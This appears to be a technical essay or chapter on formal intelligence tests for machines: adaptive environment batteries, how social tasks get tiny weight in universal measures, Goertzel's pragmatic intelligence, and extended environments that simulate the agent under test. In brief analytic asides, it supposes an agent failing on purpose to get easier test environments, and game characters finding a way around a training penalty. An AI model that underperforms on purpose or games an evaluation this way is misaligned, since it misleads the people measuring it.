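Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already proposed a different kind of test in 2010, which chooses its environments much more selectively. It is meant to work for any person, animal or machine, however slow or fast, and to give a rough score whenever the tester stops it. They made four main changes to Legg and Hutter's measure:

- **Actions must always matter.** At every point, at least two possible courses of action must lead to different rewards within a set number of steps. This excludes environments that always pay the same. It would also exclude Leike and Hutter's threat of zero reward forever, although not a version where the rewards after breaking the rule still vary slightly.
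- **Guessing must earn nothing.** Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0.
- **Slow environments count as complex.** Complexity is the length of the program plus the logarithm of its longest response time. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this can be computed if the number of rounds is limited.
- **The score is an average reward instead of a total**, so an agent can't raise it just by playing more rounds.

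The test starts with an environment of complexity 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. When the time is up, it calculates the agent's average reward *r* and moves to a new environment. It multiplies the complexity by 1 + *r*/2 and the time limit by 1.5. An agent that averages 0.5 at complexity 8 therefore moves up to 10, and one that averages −0.5 moves down to 6. The final score is the average of *r* over all the environments.

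An agent might try to cheat by deliberately failing so that it gets easy environments again. But complexity falls in proportion to the negative reward, so returning to much easier environments requires large losses, which count towards the final score.

Slow agents are at a disadvantage. A person can't do anything in a microsecond, so the early environments give a reward of zero. The time limit reaches one second after about 34 environments. Together these last about two seconds, but each counts as much as a later one that lasts several minutes. An hour-long test would include about 52 environments, so roughly two-thirds of a person's results would come from environments that ended in less than a second. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend speed to count, but expect it to matter less in longer tests. They also describe a version that ignores speed by counting rounds instead of time, and note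 that testers can change the starting values.

### People against Q-learning

The ANYNT research project built a prototype of this kind of test. Insa Cabrera used it to compare people with Q-learning in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), a master's thesis supervised by Hernández-Orallo. Insa Cabrera wanted to check that the test gave sensible results for a standard algorithm, and to find out whether the gap between people's scores and the algorithm's matched the real difference in intelligence.

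Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe the project's environments, in which an agent moves between connected cells that also contain two objects called Good and Evil. Good leaves rewards behind and Evil leaves penalties. Both objects behave according to the same rules, so an agent that moves at random should gain nothing on average. According to Legg and Veness, the environments in the experiments had only three, six or nine cells. The cells were connected at random, and the rewarding and punishing cells changed along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program.

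People did no better than Q-learning. That is a very bad result for a test of general intelligence, because Q-learning is a simple method that can't hold a conversation or plan a journey. Insa Cabrera proposes refinements, including adjusting complexity better, making the results more reliable and adding environments with social behaviour.

Legg and Veness suspect that people did poorly because the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms. This is plausible because, with so few cells, Q-learning can keep an accurate table of which actions bring reward in each situation, while a person has to remember them. Natural environments have objects, distances and other people, which human minds are much better prepared for. The prototype also sampled from a narrow class of environments instead of all computable ones, so the result is stronger evidence against this sample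 than against universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter had considered another explanation in 2007. They noted that much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might have about as much universal intelligence as a person. If a better test gave the same result, supporters of the measure would have to accept that conclusion or change the weights.

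### Spreading the weight over difficulties and solutions

Hernández-Orallo later proposed changing the weights. His policy-general intelligence gives equal weight to different levels of difficulty, and to different solutions at each level. A solution is a policy, or rule for how to act, that does well enough at a task. To choose a task, the tester first picks a difficulty at random from a fixed range, then a solution of that difficulty, and finally a task that it solves. In symbols, the weight of task μ is

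*w*(μ) = Σ *p*(*h*) *p*(σ | *h*) *p*(μ | σ),

summing over difficulties *h* and solutions σ, where *p*(*h*) is the same for every difficulty in the range and *p*(σ | *h*) is the same for every solution of that difficulty.

For example, suppose there are three levels of difficulty, each with a weight of 1/3, and one of them has only two solutions. One solution works for 99 tasks and the other for a single task. Each of these two solutions has a weight of 1/6, so the single task gets the whole 1/6, while each of the 99 gets 1/594. A system that had learned only the solution to the 99 tasks would get half the points at that level, instead of the 99% it would get if the tasks had equal weights.

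Simple tasks no longer dominate the score either. If the learner and the specialist from the earlier example faced only their three environments, and each environment had one solution of a different difficulty, all three would have equal weight and the specialist would win by 0.53 to 0.47. When all difficulties have equal weight, the score is also closely related to capability, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defined in 2021 as the area under a curve of success against difficulty.

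The tester still has to make several arbitrary choices. One is the maximum difficulty, which is needed because equal weights are impossible over an infinite range. For example, one system might solve every task up to difficulty 10 and none above it, while another solves 40% of the tasks at every difficulty. The first system scores higher than the second if the maximum is 20, but lower if it is 30.

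Someone also has to decide how good a policy must be to count as a solution, and which task to use for each policy, since the same policy can solve infinitely many tasks. Choosing the simplest task requires a reference machine, and so does measuring the policy's length, which is part of its difficulty.

Giving every solution the same weight may cause a new problem at high difficulties. Most long programs have no pattern that would allow them to be shortened, so most difficult solutions might be little more than arbitrary lists of instructions. Finding one would be like guessing a password. A measure with equal weights could mostly test how fast a system can search, and give very little weight to the difficult tasks that people care about.

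## Why one universal score can miss a whole subdomain

Universal intelligence covers every computable environment, including those where an agent has to bargain with, teach or outwit somebody else. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe pointed out in 2010 that these environments hardly affect the score. An environment that contains another intelligent being needs a very long program, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Generating environments at random doesn't solve this, because the chance of getting one with intelligent inhabitants is almost zero. A system could therefore score very well with no social intelligence, the ability to do well among other agents.

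### The arithmetic of a tiny weight

Suppose that social environments have a total weight of 0.001. One system, the loner, scores 0 in them and 0.9 in every other environment. Another, the all-rounder, scores 0.89 everywhere. Their totals are:

- loner: 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.8991
- all-rounder: 0.001 × 0.89 + 0.999 × 0.89 = 0.89

The loner ranks higher even though it fails completely in one subdomain. Perfect social skills would add only 0.001 to its total. In general, a system that scores *a* outside a subdomain and 0 inside it ranks above one that scores *b* everywhere if the subdomain's weight is less than 1 − *b*/*a*. In this example, that limit is about 1.1%.

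Social environments probably have a combined weight far below 0.001 in Legg and Hutter's measure. All programs that begin with the same ten binary digits have a combined weight of at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. That would be the limit for the whole subdomain if every social environment's program began with the same ten-digit component for running the other agents. With a 100-digit component, the limit would be less than one part in 10³⁰.

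Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite a study in which children and chimpanzees had very similar skills for dealing with the physical world, but the children were better at dealing with the social world. If two closely related species can differ in this way, machines presumably could too, and a total that gives social tasks a low weight could miss the difference. The low weight would do little harm if systems that did well on other tasks nearly always did well socially too, because the total would then predict social intelligence without testing it, much as a short battery predicts people's results on other tests.

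In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) describe this problem in an early version of their own test, where the only other agents were the objects Good and Evil. The language for programming these agents could express any behaviour a computer can produce, but the simplicity weighting made them so unsophisticated that it was very difficult to find any social behaviour. They mention this as one possible reason why people scored no better than simple learning algorithms. Another is that the test gave too little importance to acquiring knowledge step by step.

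### Alexander's generalisation

Alexander argues in *Extended subdomains* that the problem arises wherever researchers test systems with a collection of simple test cases, or with a simple procedure for generating them, and not only when they measure universal intelligence. In an old Atari game, for example, the enemies follow short scripts. Giving an enemy real intelligence would require a program far more complex than the game, and a randomly generated script would almost never be intelligent.

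To make the argument general, Alexander defines a subdomain of AGI formally. It has five parts, (*A*, *U*_A, *T*, *U*_T, *L*):

- *A* is a set of programs, called AIs, written in the language *U*_A.
- *T* is a set of programs, called test-cases, written in the language *U*_T, which extends *U*_A.
- *L*(*a*, *t*, *n*) is a computable function that gives the performance of AI *a* on test-case *t* at step *n*.

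If two programs compute the same function, either both belong to *A* or neither does, and the same goes for *T*. A subdomain is "code-independent" if the scores also depend only on what the programs compute. In the lamp game, *a* could be the agent that presses buttons at random, *t* could be the game, and *L*(*a*, *t*, 3) would be the reward in the third round.

This definition is broad enough that Atari games form a subdomain, and so do Atari games with an even number of levels. Its breadth lets Alexander show that the same gap can appear in many subdomains, but the missing ability is always social intelligence. The argument about tiny weights also applies to reading. The program for an environment that requires English must include a vocabulary and a grammar, so universal intelligence gives reading almost no weight.

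Alexander's argument rests on three claims:

1. Any test-case with real intelligence built into it must be highly complex.
2. Almost none of the programs of any given length are AGIs, so a simple procedure has a negligible chance of generating such a test-case.
3. A test of social intelligence requires interaction with real intelligence.

The claim about complexity is doubtful if complexity means program length. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel notes that, with nearly infinite computing power, a very brief program could be almost optimally intelligent. For example, Go has very simple rules, and a short program could play it perfectly by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game, although in practice it would never finish its first move. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so this opponent counts as simple. This doesn't solve the problem for the tests, because a battery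 can't use an opponent that never moves, and even a "very brief" program may have hundreds of bits, enough to make its weight negligible.

A test can also use an intelligent system's answers without including the system itself. In one of Alexander's examples, an intelligent image classifier sorts pictures into two classes, and the system under test has to learn to predict the classifier's choices. He considers this test complicated because it depends on the intelligent classifier. But for a fixed set of 100 pictures, the tester needs only the classifier's 100 answers, which take up at most 100 bits however complicated the classifier is.

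Recording answers in advance works much less well if the other party has to respond to what the system does. In an exchange of 20 turns with two possible replies at each turn, a tester would need to prepare more than a million responses. This is a good reason to think that simple tests will miss negotiation or long-term cooperation, but a weaker reason to think they will miss all social intelligence, since the Sally–Anne test of false beliefs takes only a few sentences.

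The claim that intelligent programs are rare depends on the programming language. Alexander accepts that someone could design a language in which a single character runs an AGI, but expects the claim to hold for natural programming languages that weren't designed around a known AGI. That seems right for programs picked at random, but a simple procedure can do more than pick at random. Natural selection, for example, follows simple rules and produced people after billions of years. The argument therefore works only against procedures that a tester could run in practice.

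Instead of using simple test-cases, testers could recruit human opponents or build an opponent from a large neural network. Alexander objects that a neural network opponent would favour systems of the same kind, and compares this to judging a Martian by how well it can raise a human baby. The objection is serious for a test meant to cover every possible agent, but it matters much less to someone who wants to know how well a machine will get on with people.

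His own solution is to let a test-case simulate the system it is testing. The alternatives keep ordinary environments and change their weights.

### A separate score for the subdomain

The simplest repair is to score the subdomain separately. The tester takes only the environments in subdomain *S* and divides their weights by the subdomain's total weight, so that they add up to 1:

Υ_S(π) = Σ *w*(μ) *V*(π, μ) / Σ *w*(μ), with both sums over the environments μ in *S*.

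If three social environments have weights of 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001, their new weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The loner now has a social score of 0 and the all-rounder has 0.89. Publishing these scores would already help, since most evaluations produce a single number, which Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2015) complain gives little qualitative insight. If the tester still wants a total, giving the social score just over 1.1% of the weight is enough to put the all-rounder ahead.

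Some subdomains have a clear boundary. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of environments where an agent's actions affect its rewards but not what it observes next. A test restricted to these would measure how well an agent predicts sequences, without measuring how well it plans.

Nobody has found such a clear boundary for social environments. Including every environment with another agent in it isn't enough, because, as Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out, the other agent could have the intelligence of a stone. Rescaling would then bring back the original problem. Suppose one environment has an opponent that moves at random, and another has an opponent that works out the player's intentions and needs 100 more bits to describe. The first environment has about 10³⁰ times as much weight, and rescaling keeps that ratio because it divides both weights by the same number. The social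 score would mostly measure performance against very stupid opponents.

Admitting only environments whose inhabitants are intelligent enough would be circular, because the tester would already need the measure of intelligence that the test was supposed to provide.

Alexander's definition leaves open which environments a subdomain should include, and it makes membership difficult to check. Whether a program belongs to *T* depends only on the function it computes. Rice's theorem therefore implies that no algorithm can decide membership correctly for every program, unless *T* contains all programs or none. A tester can often establish that a particular game belongs in a subdomain, but an automatic generator of environments would have to use a cruder rule.

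Test designers also have to decide which subdomains to score separately. Negotiation, teaching and comforting people are all social tasks, but a system could be good at one and terrible at the others. If they share one score, a high result in one can hide a low result in another, just as it can in the original total.

### Weighting environments and goals by how likely they are

In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) observes that people and practical AI systems are partly general and partly specialised for particular environments and goals. His measure, pragmatic general intelligence, therefore replaces the simplicity weights with any distribution the tester chooses. It also separates the goal from the environment, so the same kitchen can be paired with different goals, such as cooking a meal or comforting a child.

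*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates the formula:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(*g*, μ) τ(*g*, μ, |*T*|) *V*(π, μ, *g*, *T*),

summing over environments μ, goals *g* and time intervals *T*. Here ν(μ) is the weight of the environment, and γ(*g*, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment. The value of τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over an interval of that length, and 0 otherwise. It would be 0 for comforting a child in a millisecond, for example. *V* is the reward the agent can expect for pursuing the goal during that interval.

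Suppose that a household robot spends 70% of its time in a home and 30% in a maze of warehouse shelves, and that each goal has one suitable time interval:

| Environment and goal | Weight | Loner | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse: find the exit | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Home: wash the dishes | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Home: comfort a child | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0 | 0.89 |
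| **Total** | | **0.648** | **0.89** |

The all-rounder now wins easily, because comforting a child is a common task for this robot and the task's weight no longer depends on the length of a program for a child.

Goertzel also proposes an efficient version, which divides the score by the computing resources used. A system that scores 0.8 with two units of computing would get 0.4, while a system that scores 0.6 with one unit would get 0.6.

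The drawback of a realistic distribution is that it favors systems suited to the setting it came from. The formula doesn't specify a distribution, and *The General Theory of General Intelligence* describes ν and γ as "assumed measures," so the tester has to choose them. If the tester based them on the lives of people today, a system could score badly because it was built for different conditions. A distribution based on a fishing village would also rank systems differently from one based on a bank.

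In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) object to simplified human worlds such as the "AGI preschool" that Goertzel helped to design. They argue that imitating the surroundings of adults or small children without a principled way of selecting them gives up the aim of a mathematical definition that isn't centred on humans, and that the result would be "useless far beyond human intelligence." In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) had tried to avoid both too much mathematical generality and too much resemblance to humans by using a weighting based on social interaction between agents with bodies. But this weighting also depends on an assumed measure of how simple goals and environments are.

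A task's likelihood isn't the same as its importance, even for a buyer of household robots, who may be happy with a measure that favours our own world. If getting people out of a burning house had a weight of 0.001, a robot that always failed at it but scored 0.9 on everything else would total 0.8991 and beat one that scored 0.89 throughout.

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* also defines a measure of breadth, but it barely changes when an agent fails in a subdomain with a tiny weight. The measure is the entropy of the agent's weighted successes in different contexts, each taken as a share of their total, and it is highest when the shares are equal. An agent that does equally well in four equally weighted contexts, using the same resources in each, has a breadth of 2 bits. Doing just as well in a fifth context with a weight of 0.001 would raise this by less than 0.01 bits. Breadth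 also doesn't depend on the overall level of success, so an agent that scores 0.01 in all four contexts has a breadth of 2 bits too.

### Filling environments with survivors

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggested testing many agents alone, then putting agents of similar intelligence into the same environments. A year later, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed this idea into the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. The distribution gives more weight to environments whose inhabitants have done well among other agents, rather than copying the human world.

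The process begins with an environment and a fixed number of agents, all chosen at random with simpler ones more likely. It then repeats these steps:

1. The agents act, and each receives a reward between −1 and 1.
2. Each agent dies with probability δ(1 − *R*)/2 + ε, where *R* is its average reward so far and δ and ε are small constants. A new agent takes its place.
3. With a small probability *c*, a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay.

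After *i* rounds, the weight of an environment μ with agents π₁ to πₘ is

2^(−*K*(μ)) × *q*ᵢ(π₁) × … × *q*ᵢ(πₘ),

where *q*ᵢ(π) is the probability of finding agent π after that many rounds. All the agents have the same body, and there is no mutation or sexual reproduction. Changing the environment prevents agents from surviving just because they suit one place, so the process is meant to favour agents that adapt to each other.

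How much the process can favour sociable agents depends on where the replacements come from. Suppose δ is 0.2, ε is 0.01, and a sociable agent averages a reward of 0.5 while a simple one averages −0.5. The sociable agent then has a 0.06 probability of dying each round and the simple one 0.16, so they last about 17 and 6 rounds. If the replacements come from the original distribution, the process improves the sociable agent's odds against the simple one by a factor of only 2.7 in the long run. A sociable agent that started out a trillion times rarer than the simple one would still be nearly 400 billion times rarer.

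Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also allow replacements to be drawn from the process's current distribution. The sociable agent's advantage then compounds at about 10% per round, and in theory the agent would catch up after about 290 rounds. But running the process with an actual population would first require drawing that agent, which would take about a trillion attempts. Natural selection doesn't depend on such a lucky draw, because mutations can improve an existing animal a little at a time.

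The 2011 paper doesn't recommend running this process and acknowledges that the distribution is uncomputable. It leaves many choices open, including the death rate, the number of agents and the number of rounds. The distribution also still depends on the choice of reference machine. As a practical alternative, testers could put agents of unknown ability into shared environments, keep those that earn the most reward, remove those that earn the least, and use the survivors to build a harder test. In principle, the test could keep getting harder far beyond the human level.

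However, the testers have to choose the first agents before they have measured anyone's social intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that the difficulty of a social test depends on how intelligent the other agents are, so a tester needs to know their intelligence first. The Darwin-Wallace process is meant to avoid this circularity by working in steps, each using the results of the one before. For their own experiments, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used simple agents, such as Q-learning agents, which are a reasonable start but can't negotiate.

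Alexander argues that agents generated completely at random will almost never be intelligent, but if the tester needs a method that often produces intelligent agents, building the test is nearly as hard as building AGI. This is less of a problem now that testers can use existing language models, which can at least negotiate in words, though the models' own patterns of behavior would affect the test.

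Selecting survivors doesn't remove that bias and may strengthen it. Suppose agents meet in narrow corridors and lose points when they collide. If nearly all agents keep left, those that keep right will die out, and the reverse will happen if nearly all keep right. The survivors in the two populations would be equally intelligent, but each would do badly in the other's test until it learned the local rule. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recognise a related risk, that a highly intelligent system could score below a less intelligent one at an early level, and suggest letting it try again later. That would help if the later tests suited it better, but a system that kept right in a mostly left-keeping population would meet even fewer others like itself at later levels.

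The rules for sharing rewards also affect which agents survive. In the environments that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used, agents that land on the same cell split its reward, which makes them compete. If all the agents instead pool their rewards, each one benefits whenever any of them collects a reward, so they have a reason to cooperate. Several rounds of selection under the splitting rule could leave a population of agents that are very good at reaching rewards first but have never had a reason to help each other.

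## Test environments that can simulate the system under test

Alexander proposes shortening social tests by letting them run a copy of the system under test, which can act as its opponent or partner. This requires extended environments, which can simulate the system being tested. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) introduced them for another purpose. In one of its examples, an ordinary obstacle course might have a button that makes spikes appear when a player steps on it. The extended course has no button, and the spikes appear if the player would have stepped on one had it been there.

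### The agent as an input

Call the agent's percepts (each a reward and an observation) *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and its actions *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. If nothing happens at random, an agent π is a function from histories to actions, and an ordinary environment μ is a function from histories to percepts:

*yₙ* = π(*x*₁*y*₁…*xₙ*)

*xₙ*₊₁ = μ(*x*₁*y*₁…*xₙyₙ*).

An extended environment has the agent as an additional input:

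*xₙ*₊₁ = μ(π, *x*₁*y*₁…*xₙyₙ*).

A test environment that can simulate the agent can run it on any history, including one with different rewards or one containing an action the agent never takes. The definition of an agent stays the same, so any agent built for ordinary environments can take these tests too.

Alexander and colleagues extend Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence to environments that can simulate the agent, which they call extended environments. They keep the formula Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ) but sum over these environments. They argue that an agent can do well on average only if it considers its own hypothetical behaviour, because many of the rewards would otherwise seem random. They call this ability self-reflection.

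### A reward for ignoring rewards

One such environment rewards an agent for acting as it would if every past reward had been 0. Suppose the agent can press a left or a right button and always sees the same thing. After each press, the environment runs a copy of the agent on the same history with all rewards changed to 0. The agent gains a point if the copy presses the same button and loses a point if it doesn't.

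Now take an agent that starts with left, repeats any press that has just earned a point, and otherwise switches:

| Round | Last reward | Agent's press | Copy's press | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left | left | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | left | right | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | right | right | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | right | left | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | left | left | +1 |

In round 2 the agent presses left again because left has just earned a point. It would have switched if the reward had been 0, so it loses a point. The pattern continues and the agent averages 0, while an agent that always presses left gains a point every round.

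An ordinary environment cannot implement this task, because its rewards depend only on the history. By the end of round 2, both agents have pressed left twice and seen the same rewards, so an ordinary environment would have to give them the same next reward. This one gives −1 to the first agent and +1 to the second.

A tester might try to get the same result by rewinding the environment and letting the agent play again with rewards of 0. Alexander and colleagues point out that the agent would remember the first attempt, which could change its behavior in the second. A tester who could also erase that memory would in effect have a copy of the agent.

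Extended environments can even distinguish agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment. For example, two agents might always press left but differ in what they would do if they had pressed right. One would go back to left, and the other would keep pressing right. Neither agent ever presses right in an ordinary environment, but an extended environment can simulate what would happen if it did and reward only one of them. This may be an advantage in a measure of self-reflection, but it looks more like a flaw in a measure of general ability, because two systems that always do the same thing can get different scores.

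### Playing against a copy

Alexander's fix for a subdomain adds one command to the language testers use to write tests. The command runs whichever system is taking the test. A program counts as an extended test only if replacing the command with the code of any system in the subdomain gives an ordinary test from that subdomain.

Suppose a short program *F* takes a system *a* as input and produces a game with *a* as the opponent. The ordinary version of the game has to include all of *a*'s code. Alexander proves that a single extended test, about as long as *F*, gives every system the same result as a game against itself. The extended test runs *F* with the new command in place of *a*. The proof assumes that the subdomain's scores depend only on what programs compute.

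In Alexander's example, the player plays paper-rock-scissors against a clone of itself that trains twice on every round while the player trains once. The environment needs only ten or twenty lines of code, because the clone supplies the intelligence.

This changes the weights enormously. Suppose describing the rules of a bargaining game takes 200 bits and describing a competent bargainer takes 10,000. The ordinary game then takes about 10,200 bits. If using the new command takes 20 bits, the extended game takes only 220, so its weight is 2⁹⁹⁸⁰ times as large.

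But 2⁻²²⁰ is still less than 10⁻⁶⁶. In the earlier example, social tasks needed just over 1.1% of the total weight to put the all-rounder ahead of the loner. This game's weight is far smaller because the repair leaves out the description of the opponent but still counts the description of the game.

Together, the extended environments could have a large share of the total weight. If a language has nine equally likely symbols and one of them runs the agent, about 69% of random ten-symbol programs will contain that symbol. Most of these programs won't be social environments, though. Some will ignore the copy's answer, and others will be more like the environment that rewards an agent for ignoring rewards. Alexander acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to pick out the social environments, and claims only that the theorem "at least partly solves" the problem. A tester could choose some social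 games by hand and score them separately, but the weights would then depend on the tester's judgement instead of program length.

### Whether a clone is a good opponent

Alexander argues that playing with your own clone can be social, because an agent's behaviour depends on its training as well as its code. If a test trained the clone on 50 years of random experiences before a game of chess, a human-like player might not even recognise it. Alexander also argues that a clone is fairer than a fixed opponent, since a tester would judge a Martian by how well it raises a Martian baby, not a human one.

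A more serious objection is that, under this definition, the test would give beginner and champion chess players the same score. If two identical players take turns with the white pieces, each can expect half the points, regardless of how well they play.

Extra training for the clone doesn't solve this. A system that always plays rock learns nothing from extra training, so it draws every game with its clone. A fast learner might lose to a clone that has trained twice as much, and would then score below the system that always plays rock.

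Cooperative games work better because two copies of a good negotiator may both profit, while two copies of a poor one get nothing if they can't agree on a price. However, copies share the same habits. In the earlier corridor example, a system that always keeps left will never collide with its copy but may collide with systems that keep right. Success with a copy is therefore only weak evidence that a system can cooperate with different systems.

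### Twenty-five environments and a reality check

Alexander and colleagues published a library of 25 equally weighted extended environments. In one, the agent has to judge statements about what it would do, such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1." Another rewards the agent for behaving as if it had a particular learning rate. In a third, the agent plays a prediction game against an opponent that uses the agent's own decision rule.

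They also included a version of each environment with all rewards reversed, so that an agent that ignores its surroundings should score 0. They ran six agents for 100,000 steps in every environment and repeated this with five sets of random numbers.

They then tested a modification called the reality check. Before each action, the modified agent checks whether it would itself have taken every earlier action in the history. If so, it acts like the original agent. If not, it repeats its first action from then on. The history always passes this check in ordinary environments, so the modification affects only simulated copies with impossible histories.

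For example, when the two-button agent from before is given the reality check, it presses left in round 2, but with rewards of 0 it would have pressed right. The copy's history is therefore impossible from round 3 onwards, and the copy freezes on left. The real agent loses a point in rounds 2 and 3, switches to left in round 4, and gains a point in every round after that.

These were the overall scores:

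| Agent | Original | With reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

DQN is a version of Q-learning with a neural network. A2C and PPO use neural networks to adjust the probability of each action. The reality check raised the scores of all four standard learning algorithms, though only slightly for A2C.

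The agent Simple scores highest. It takes the first action on its list that has never led to a punishment after the current observation, and it doesn't examine itself. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that its success reflects the library's lack of sophistication.

An agent can score highly because its habits happen to suit the environment, as Simple does when agents are rewarded for ignoring rewards. If all rewards were 0, Simple would always take its first action. It also starts with that action in the real environment, and because it is never punished, it keeps taking it and gains a point every time. In the opposite version, it loses one point, switches to its second action, and gains a point every time after that.

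The results for the reality check have a similar weakness. Alexander and colleagues consider it plausible that an agent becomes more self-reflective by checking its past actions. But the two-button agent's higher score is poor evidence of self-knowledge. The agent made all its real decisions with the same rule as before, and earned more because its copy had become easier to predict.

The reality check could also lower a score, for instance in an environment that punishes any agent whose copy freezes. Alexander and colleagues find such environments contrived, but concede that the choice of reference machine could give them most of the weight.

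They later combined two of their environments with CartPole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. In one version, the agent has two joysticks that move the cart identically. CartPole normally gives one point per step, but here the agent gets −1 for a step if it uses a different joystick from the one it would have used if all rewards had been 0. DQN and PPO each played 10,000 episodes of both combinations, and the experiment was repeated ten times. The reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both combinations. This is better evidence that the effect isn't limited to toy environments, but it doesn't show that self-reflection caused it.

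### The tempting button

A low score is also hard to interpret, as another environment in the library shows. The agent walks through a series of rooms, a quarter of which have a button. It gains a point for pushing the button and loses one for leaving it alone. In a room without a button, the agent's action doesn't affect its score. Instead, it loses a point if it would have pushed a button there and gains one if it wouldn't have.

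An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per room, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. An agent that pushes with probability *p* averages 0.5 − *p*, so one that pushes at random half the time averages 0.

All four learning algorithms did worse than that. Q-learning averaged −0.449, which by the same formula corresponds to pushing about 95% of the time. DQN averaged −0.467 (about 97%), A2C −0.498 (nearly 100%) and PPO −0.242 (about 74%). PPO did best of the four here, but its overall score on the library was close to the random agent's, so it may have learned less than the others.

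*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) helps to explain these results. It studies environments that depend on an agent's policy as well as its actions. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. In one version, an agent that always takes just the closed box gets 10 and one that always takes both gets 5, even though taking both adds 5 whatever the predictor has done.

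Bell and colleagues studied agents that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the best one. They proved that if such an agent settles on a policy, and keeps trying every action often enough to estimate its value accurately, every action it takes must be the best one given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, it can therefore only settle on taking both boxes. Likewise, it can only settle on pushing the tempting button, because whenever there is a button, pushing it earns two points more than leaving it.

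Even an agent that knows exactly what it would do in every room might still push the button, because each push gains a point and loses none later. To do well, the agent has to choose a whole policy instead of choosing each action separately. The tempting button therefore tests how an agent makes decisions as well as how well it knows itself.

Policies can matter in a similar way outside these puzzles, as in Bell and colleagues' example of self-driving cars. Careful driving may look like the best choice in a trial where other drivers don't know how cautious a car is. Once drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, they may cut in front of them more often, and some reportedly already do.

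Researchers are also building agents for such environments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses the policy with the best expected reward in the worst case it considers possible. The agent finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. So far it handles only simple problems with a limited number of outcomes and a situation that doesn't change.

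### Making a faithful copy

To run an extended test, a tester must be able to find out what the system would do after an invented history. Alexander notes that source code makes this possible for software, but that people are practically impossible to test this way. Even a perfect genetic clone wouldn't have the person's lifetime of learning. Researchers therefore can't compare a machine's score on these tests with a human one.

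Testers don't always need access to the code. Some language models receive the whole conversation as input each time they answer, so a tester could change every reward in the transcript to 0 and submit the edited transcript as a new conversation. This works only if the transcript contains everything the model uses, so hidden reasoning or notes saved from earlier sessions could make the result wrong.

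Randomness causes another problem. An agent that chooses between left and right by tossing a coin ignores rewards completely, so it ought to get full marks for ignoring them. But its copy tosses a separate coin, so the two agree only half the time and the agent averages 0.

Alexander and colleagues recognise that randomness can make their method fail. They recommend it for agents whose copies act identically after identical training within the same run of a program. An agent can meet this condition and still vary its behaviour by reading from a fixed list of random numbers. Alexander and colleagues had to modify DQN, A2C and PPO to meet the condition, so the published scores are for these modified versions.

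Alexander and Pedersen (2022), in *Pseudo-visibility*, explain that when an agent and its simulated copy share a random number generator, each decision can change the generator's state, so the copy gets a different number from the real agent even if their training is the same. They suggest giving each agent its own generator and updating it only during training.

Outside resources can also connect the agent to its copy. Alexander and colleagues mention agents that read and write files, because a copy could change a file that the real agent uses later. Email, web searches and online purchases would therefore be at least as difficult. If the real agent books a train seat, its copy might find the train full or book a second seat. The tester could give the copy an imitation of the booking system, but any difference from the real system could change what the copy does.

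The amount of computation depends on the environment. If the environment rewards the agent for ignoring rewards, the tester can keep one copy of the agent and train it alongside the real one. Another environment rewards the agent for acting as it would if its history had happened in reverse. Each new event goes at the beginning of the copy's history, so the tester has to train a new copy from scratch at every step. Over 100,000 steps, this would take about five billion training steps.

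### Guards that pretend not to see

Alexander and Pedersen suggest that extended environments could be used beyond measuring intelligence, to train video game characters to ignore a player who has become "pseudo-visible", perhaps by drinking a potion. During training, the environment checks what a character would have done if the player had been invisible, and penalizes the character if it did anything else.

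The character can still decide that reacting is worth the penalty. If a guard loses 3 points for reacting and 10 for losing a treasure, the guard should react once the chance of losing the treasure is above 30%, assuming that reacting would prevent the theft. Characters might also find ways around the penalty. One soldier could accept it and point at the player, and the others could then shoot in that direction without being penalized.

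Alexander and Pedersen doubt that current learning algorithms would learn what causes the penalty on their own, so they describe a program that computes what the character would do if the player were invisible and adds the result to what the character sees. The character then only has to learn that acting differently loses points. They argue informally that this should help, but report no experiment.

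They also prove that the environment could supply the same answer, with the same effect on the character's actions and rewards. A character could therefore do well in this environment without working out for itself what it would have done.

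## Measuring how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks

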